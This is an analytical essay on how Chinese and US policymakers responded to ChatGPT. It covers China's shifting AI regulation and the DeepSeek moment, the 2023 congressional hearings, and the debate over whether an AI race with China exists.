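Singer and Sheehan explain these events by arguing that China's leaders loosen control over AI when they think China is behind and tighten it when they feel strong. From 2017 to early 2020, in what they call the "Go-Go Era", the government invested heavily in AI and regulated it little. In the "Crackdown Era" that followed, it fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and introduced rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. ChatGPT then showed China's leaders that the country had fallen behind, which began a "Catch-Up Era" that lasted until early 2025.

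ChatGPT's release added to other bad news for China that winter. According to Singer and Sheehan, economic growth had dropped to 3.1 per cent in 2022. In November and December, crowds protested against the government's Covid lockdowns, many holding blank sheets of paper. The American chip controls looked at the time like a threat to the survival of Chinese AI, though they turned out to be easier to cope with than people feared. By June 2023 youth unemployment had reached 21.3 per cent. Any of these might have persuaded the party to put growth ahead of control.

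It is hard to give ChatGPT most of the credit for the loosening of the rules between the April draft and the final version in July. The CAC published the draft more than four months after ChatGPT's release, when everybody in the industry knew that the Americans were ahead, and it was still extraordinarily strict. The American lead did not change much between April and July, but scholars and companies objected to the draft, and six other government bodies joined the CAC in issuing the rules. The second to sign was the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy. Its influence was growing outside AI too, since new regulations of all kinds now had to pass a review of their economic effects, which looks more like a response to a weak economy than to ChatGPT.

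On the other hand, Baidu would have had little to lobby for without ChatGPT, and some scholars did cite the danger of falling behind. Zhang Linghan, a leading legal scholar of AI, took the title of an analysis from a party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. The Go-Go Era offers some support for the theory. The party thought China was behind then and went easy on AI, even though the economy was growing by about 6.5 per cent a year and gave it no pressing reason to do so. However, there was also much less AI to regulate. ChatGPT probably explains why China wanted chatbots so urgently and why it needed rules for them in 2023, while the economy explains a good part of why the final rules were softer than the draft.

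### Did China care about language models?

The Diplomat's *China Isn’t Losing Sleep Over ChatGPT*, written before the final rules, argued that Beijing was never very alarmed. Manufacturing's share of the economy is more than twice as large in China as in the United States, and ChatGPT was expected to help office workers most. Chinese researchers had specialised in other areas, such as computer vision. Huawei's chief executive had said in February that the company would concentrate on industrial uses of AI rather than chatbots. A chatbot that makes things up is also a bigger problem in a country where the wrong political remark can lead to arrest. The article acknowledged that Chinese companies had rushed to copy ChatGPT, but found little sign that the leadership shared their excitement.

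The article was right about state funding. Two years later, MERICS's *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* found that the state gave its heaviest support to chips and much less direct help to language models. The article also treated the new regulations as a sign that the government would remain wary of such models. This has held up badly, since the government softened the rules and then approved more than a hundred models. Manufacturing has not turned out to be a reason for indifference either. *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”* (Kong and Li, 2026) describes the government's "AI+" programme, which aims to put AI into every sector. Chinese factories already use AI for inspection and scheduling.

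Some of China's best-known scientists instead questioned whether language models could lead to artificial general intelligence. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collects their statements. Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, compared China's progress with language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. Zhu founded the institute on the premise that such models are a dead end, so his criticism was to be expected. Tang Jie's view is more informative because he founded Zhipu and designs language models himself. He expected larger models to keep improving for a long time, but did not think size alone guaranteed general AI, and wanted models that could act in the physical world.

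These doubts had some influence on policy. On 30 May 2023 the city of Beijing issued measures for general AI that included research on robots and on systems modelled on the brain. The city included these alternatives as a hedge, but four of the five items in the section that mentions them are about large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT.

### After DeepSeek

DeepSeek's R1 model restored the confidence that ChatGPT had damaged. China's leaders seemed surprised by its success in January 2025, according to Singer and Sheehan, and responded by inviting AI pioneers to high-level party meetings and urging local governments to use the technology. Private investors were less impressed, and venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter compared with a year earlier. DeepSeek also came under tighter control. Provincial officials reportedly screened its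 potential investors, and some employees had to hand in their passports.

Baidu was now trying to catch up with another Chinese company, DeepSeek. It had been charging 59.9 yuan a month for its best chatbot, but in February 2025 it announced that ERNIE Bot would be free, after competitors had reduced its early lead (Fortune, 2025). In March it released a reasoning model, ERNIE X1, to compete with DeepSeek's R1, according to Bloomberg's *Baidu releases reasoning AI model to take on DeepSeek* (2025). In late 2026 the best Chinese models are still some months behind the best American ones, much as Kong and Li found in January, but developers around the world build on the Chinese models because they can download and adapt them freely, as Stanford HAI describes.

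## The US Congress in 2023 and the argument about a race with China

Members of Congress had less reason than Google or Baidu to feel beaten by ChatGPT, since an American company had made it, but they still responded quickly. The Senate and the House each held a hearing on AI on 8 March 2023, fourteen weeks after the release, and other committees held their own between April and July. Some hearings were mainly about harm to Americans, and others were about rivalry with China.

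### Harm to Americans

On 8 March, senators on the Homeland Security committee heard mostly about automated systems that had treated people unfairly. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, described a Michigan system that had wrongly marked up to 40,000 unemployment claims as fraudulent, and an automated video interview that rated a reporter a 73 per cent match for a company even though the reporter had answered in German. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, expected more powerful systems such as ChatGPT to cause similar harms, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Senator Ron Johnson announced that Republicans would boycott the hearing because the chairman, Gary Peters, would not let the psychologist Jordan Peterson testify by video. Johnson first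 read out part of Peterson's statement, in which Peterson rated ChatGPT as more intelligent than 75 per cent of people based on its score in a college entrance test.

The best-known hearing, on 16 May, was also about harm. Richard Blumenthal opened it by playing a text by ChatGPT, read in a voice that software had cloned from his speeches. He then asked what would have happened if the text had endorsed Vladimir Putin. The transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows that his biggest worry was job losses and that he wanted Congress not to repeat its failure to regulate social media. The witnesses were Sam Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist known for his criticism of current AI. A memorandum by the law firm Akin Gump (2023) lists the senators' concerns as intellectual property, disinformation, privacy and jobs, and reports that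 the witnesses favoured licensing and transparency rules. Montgomery was less keen on licensing than the other two and wanted to regulate particular uses of AI.

### Rivalry with China

The two Armed Services committees, which oversee the military, concentrated on America's rivals. At the Senate's hearing on 19 April, Joe Manchin said that the "seeming overnight success" of ChatGPT and similar systems had "reinforced our instincts" about AI's importance to the Pentagon. The witnesses spent much of their time discussing the data that American weapons generate but nobody collects, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

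Senator Mike Rounds asked them about an open letter in which AI experts and industry leaders had just called for a six-month pause in development. All three opposed a pause. Shyam Sankar of Palantir, which sells software to the military, asked what would be different in "five months and 29 days" apart from a lost advantage. Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that works for the Pentagon, thought nobody could verify an international pause. But he said the strongest argument for one was that American laboratories needed to protect their models better from theft.

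On 18 July 2023, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that "AI is China's Apollo Project", a line TIME quoted in its report. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine* (2024), he said that China would spend about three times as much on AI that year as the US government and had launched 79 large language models since 2020. Ro Khanna, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said that China devoted almost ten times as large a share of its military budget to AI as the United States did. The two spending comparisons measure different things, and neither man gave a source for his in his opening statement. Wang also wanted Congress to invest in data and testing, and Scale stood to benefit because it prepared data for the US government and offered testing.

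Two House hearings covered a mix of these subjects. Nancy Mace opened the one on the afternoon of 8 March with a statement, then revealed that ChatGPT had written it. Members of her subcommittee asked about jobs, racial bias and telephone scams, but Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, kept returning to China. "Fundamentally, this is a race," he told them, and he called it a national emergency, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Advances in AI* (2023). The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee held the other hearing on 22 June, with the subtitle "Advancing Innovation Towards the National Interest", according to its *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The witnesses listed in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) included a venture capitalist, the head of the AI company Hugging Face, a Harvard researcher on responsible AI, and Matheny, who was testifying for at least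 the third time since March.

### The words they used

Nobody said "Sputnik" at either hearing on 8 March, at the Armed Services hearing in April, or in the members' opening statements on 16 May and 18 July.

Speakers at the hearings did use the word "race", but often not about competition with China. In the Senate on 8 March, Peters used it in a list of grounds for discrimination, next to sex and age, and Matheny used it twice for the contest between hackers and the people who defend against them. Only Kyrsten Sinema spoke of winning "the AI race" against China, although Peters said that the Chinese government was "racing" to lead. In the House that afternoon, Schmidt used the word about China, and Gerry Connolly asked for something like "the race to the moon" in AI and several other technologies. The index to the April transcript lists two uses of "race", 14 of "China" and 75 of "data".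 In May, Blumenthal hoped to avoid "a race to the bottom", by which he meant companies taking less care as they competed. Of the three senators who made opening statements that day, only Josh Hawley mentioned China, in a list of places where people were developing AI.

Members of Congress and witnesses sometimes drew comparisons to the space race, but to its end. Wang's comparison to Apollo is odd if taken literally. Apollo was the American response to a Soviet lead, so the comparison makes China the country catching up and the United States the one about to lose the race to the moon.

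Most of the witnesses thought that the United States was ahead. Matheny told the Senate in March that it led "by most measures", and Schmidt told the House that it was "not that far ahead". In July, Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, said that a year earlier he would have given the United States the advantage in algorithms and China the advantage in data, and called hardware a toss-up. Large language models had since made him more confident in the American position, unlike Sputnik, which had shaken Americans' confidence in 1957. He said that Americans dominated the science behind the models, that export controls were limiting China's hardware, and that China's censorship might spoil its data.

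### How much ChatGPT changed the agenda

Hawley said in May that "a year ago, we couldn't have had this hearing" because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". His remark is good evidence that the technology's new prominence had caught the senators' attention. Altman similarly wrote in his testimony, which appears in dig.watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023), that public discussion of generative AI had "advanced dramatically" since his company launched ChatGPT. He was defending OpenAI's practice of releasing its systems early, so he had an interest in describing the attention as a benefit.

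Hawley's remark is less accurate about Congress itself. Years earlier, Congress had set up a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt chaired. In March 2021 the commission published a report of about 800 pages, and Schmidt testified about it to a House subcommittee soon afterwards. In March 2023 he estimated that Congress and the government had adopted about half of the commission's recommendations. Members who followed defence had been hearing about China and AI for years before ChatGPT brought the subject to everyone else's attention.

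The usual statistic for this change comes from Stanford's AI Index, an annual report on the field, which counts 88 federal bills on AI in 2022 and 181 in 2023. Part of that increase probably reflects the start of a new Congress in January 2023. Each Congress lasts two years, and members introduce more bills in the first year because those bills can still pass in the second. An earlier edition of the AI Index counted 130 bills in 2021, the first year of the previous Congress. The number therefore fell by about a third from 2021 to 2022, which probably reflects the same cycle rather than a loss of interest in AI.

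The number of bills rose by about 39 per cent between the first years of the two Congresses, from 130 to 181. This figure is rough, because the 130 comes from a different edition and a small change in the search terms could add or remove dozens of bills. Some of the increase would probably have happened without ChatGPT, since the number had been rising steeply from a single bill in 2015. Introducing a bill also takes little effort, so the count is a better measure of what members wanted to be seen working on than of what they achieved.

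### What came of it

Connolly told the March hearing that he "wouldn't bet the farm" on quick federal regulation, and Congress passed no general law on AI in 2023 or 2024. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's majority leader, held nine closed meetings on AI, which he called Insight Forums, between September and December 2023. The heads of the largest technology companies came to the first one. In May 2024, Schumer and three colleagues published a "roadmap" for legislation that called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence. They took that figure from Schmidt's commission, which had proposed it more than a year before ChatGPT existed.

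President Biden moved faster than Congress. His executive order of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make companies tell the government when they trained the most powerful models and how those models did in safety tests. Matheny had recommended almost exactly this to the Armed Services subcommittee in April. Politico later reported that RAND had helped draft the order, so the idea may not have reached the White House through the hearing. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and in July his administration published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*.

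The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, almost eight weeks before ChatGPT's release. No other American measure hurt Chinese AI companies more. Matheny praised these controls in April 2023 and wanted stronger ones. If a Sputnik moment means mobilising against a rival, much of the American mobilisation came before ChatGPT. After the release, American policymakers largely tried to understand and restrain a new American product. They saw China as a further reason to hurry or, for some, to leave the companies alone.

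### The case for racing

The race narrative is the claim that the United States and China are racing to build the most powerful AI and that one of them must win. Its supporters at the hearings gave better arguments for it than the slogan alone.

Schmidt argued that AI speeds up research in biology, materials and almost every other field, so a country that leads in AI will eventually lead in those fields too. He also argued that AI reflects the values of the people who build it, and that Congress can regulate American systems but "can't pass a law" to change what companies do in China. In April, Sankar had a recent example in the draft rules for generative AI that China's internet regulator had published eight days earlier. He worried that chatbots built to uphold socialism might become the world standard. Schmidt most feared a war that lasts a millisecond, too short for any human to make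 a decision. He admitted that he had no good solution, but he still thought the United States would have to stay ahead, because the knowledge was spreading too quickly to keep secret.

Matheny made the most careful version of the argument. He wanted democracies to keep the lead partly so that they could set strict safety standards, with licences for large models, tests before release, and limits on publishing models that others could misuse. Sankar and Josh Lospinoso, the third witness in April, also accepted regulation. People at the hearings used the argument about China much more against a pause than against regulation. Schmidt came closest to using it against regulation when he joked that Europe would lead in regulation "and, therefore, not lead in anything else".

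### The critics

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of AI at the University of Cambridge, argues that the idea of a race with China to build superhuman AI was largely an American construction. He finds little evidence that China's leaders had committed to such a race. He also thinks the idea could become self-fulfilling, because Chinese leaders may decide they have to compete if American officials and companies keep announcing that they must dominate AI before China does.

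The hearings offer some support for this worry. In April, Matheny suggested that the United States look for ways to "slow down progress elsewhere", such as attacking other countries' models and poisoning their data. Lospinoso made a similar proposal. The Senate published the transcript, and a Chinese official who read it would have had a reasonable argument for spending more on AI, regardless of their earlier views.

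Supporters of the race narrative reply that China announced its own ambitions. Matheny and Schmidt both cited its 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The plan shows that China wanted to compete, but not that it was racing towards superhuman AI, and its government has put much of its effort into chips and factories. Supporters can also say that intentions change faster than capabilities, so relying on China's lack of interest would be rash. This reply is stronger, though it is a better argument for staying ahead than for hurrying. Mike Gallagher, who chaired the July hearing, mentioned that Elon Musk had told members the week before that China was on "Team Humanity". Gallagher was not persuaded, and expected the Chinese Communist Party to use AI to perfect its model of surveillance at home and then export it.

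Much of this disagreement depends on what each government would do if it trusted the other to be careful. Suppose both would rather go slowly together than rush together, and each mainly fears being the only one to go slowly. Then each will rush if it expects the other to, and talk of a race can produce one. Agreements and inspections could help by changing what each side expects. But if winning is worth so much that each government would rush even against a careful rival, reassurance will achieve little, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning is much weaker. Schmidt, who spoke of "trillions of dollars of wealth" for American firms, seemed to believe winning was worth that much. The hearings produced hardly any evidence about which description fits China, because no witness had much to report about what Chinese leaders privately wanted.

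The narrative's supporters also had more to gain from it than its critics. Wang and Sankar sold AI to the Pentagon, and Schmidt had invested in the industry. This doesn't make them wrong, and Matheny, who had nothing to sell, agreed with them about the pause. But people had also stood to gain from promoting the belief in a missile gap, and Congress had few ways to check figures like Wang's.

### Schumer and DeepSeek

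In January 2025, after the success of DeepSeek's R1 model, Schumer noted on the Senate floor that people were calling it a Sputnik moment for America, a term nobody had used in the spring of 2023. He said this was why he had made AI a priority in the previous Congress. This was partly true. When he launched his AI effort in June 2023, he had warned that the Chinese Communist Party might leap ahead and set the rules. But he had also talked about jobs, elections, copyright and the difficulty of explaining what AI systems do, and several of his forums dealt with such matters. In 2025 he singled out the reason that DeepSeek's success had made look strongest, and presented two years of mostly domestic work as preparation for a Chinese breakthrough that had not happened at the time.
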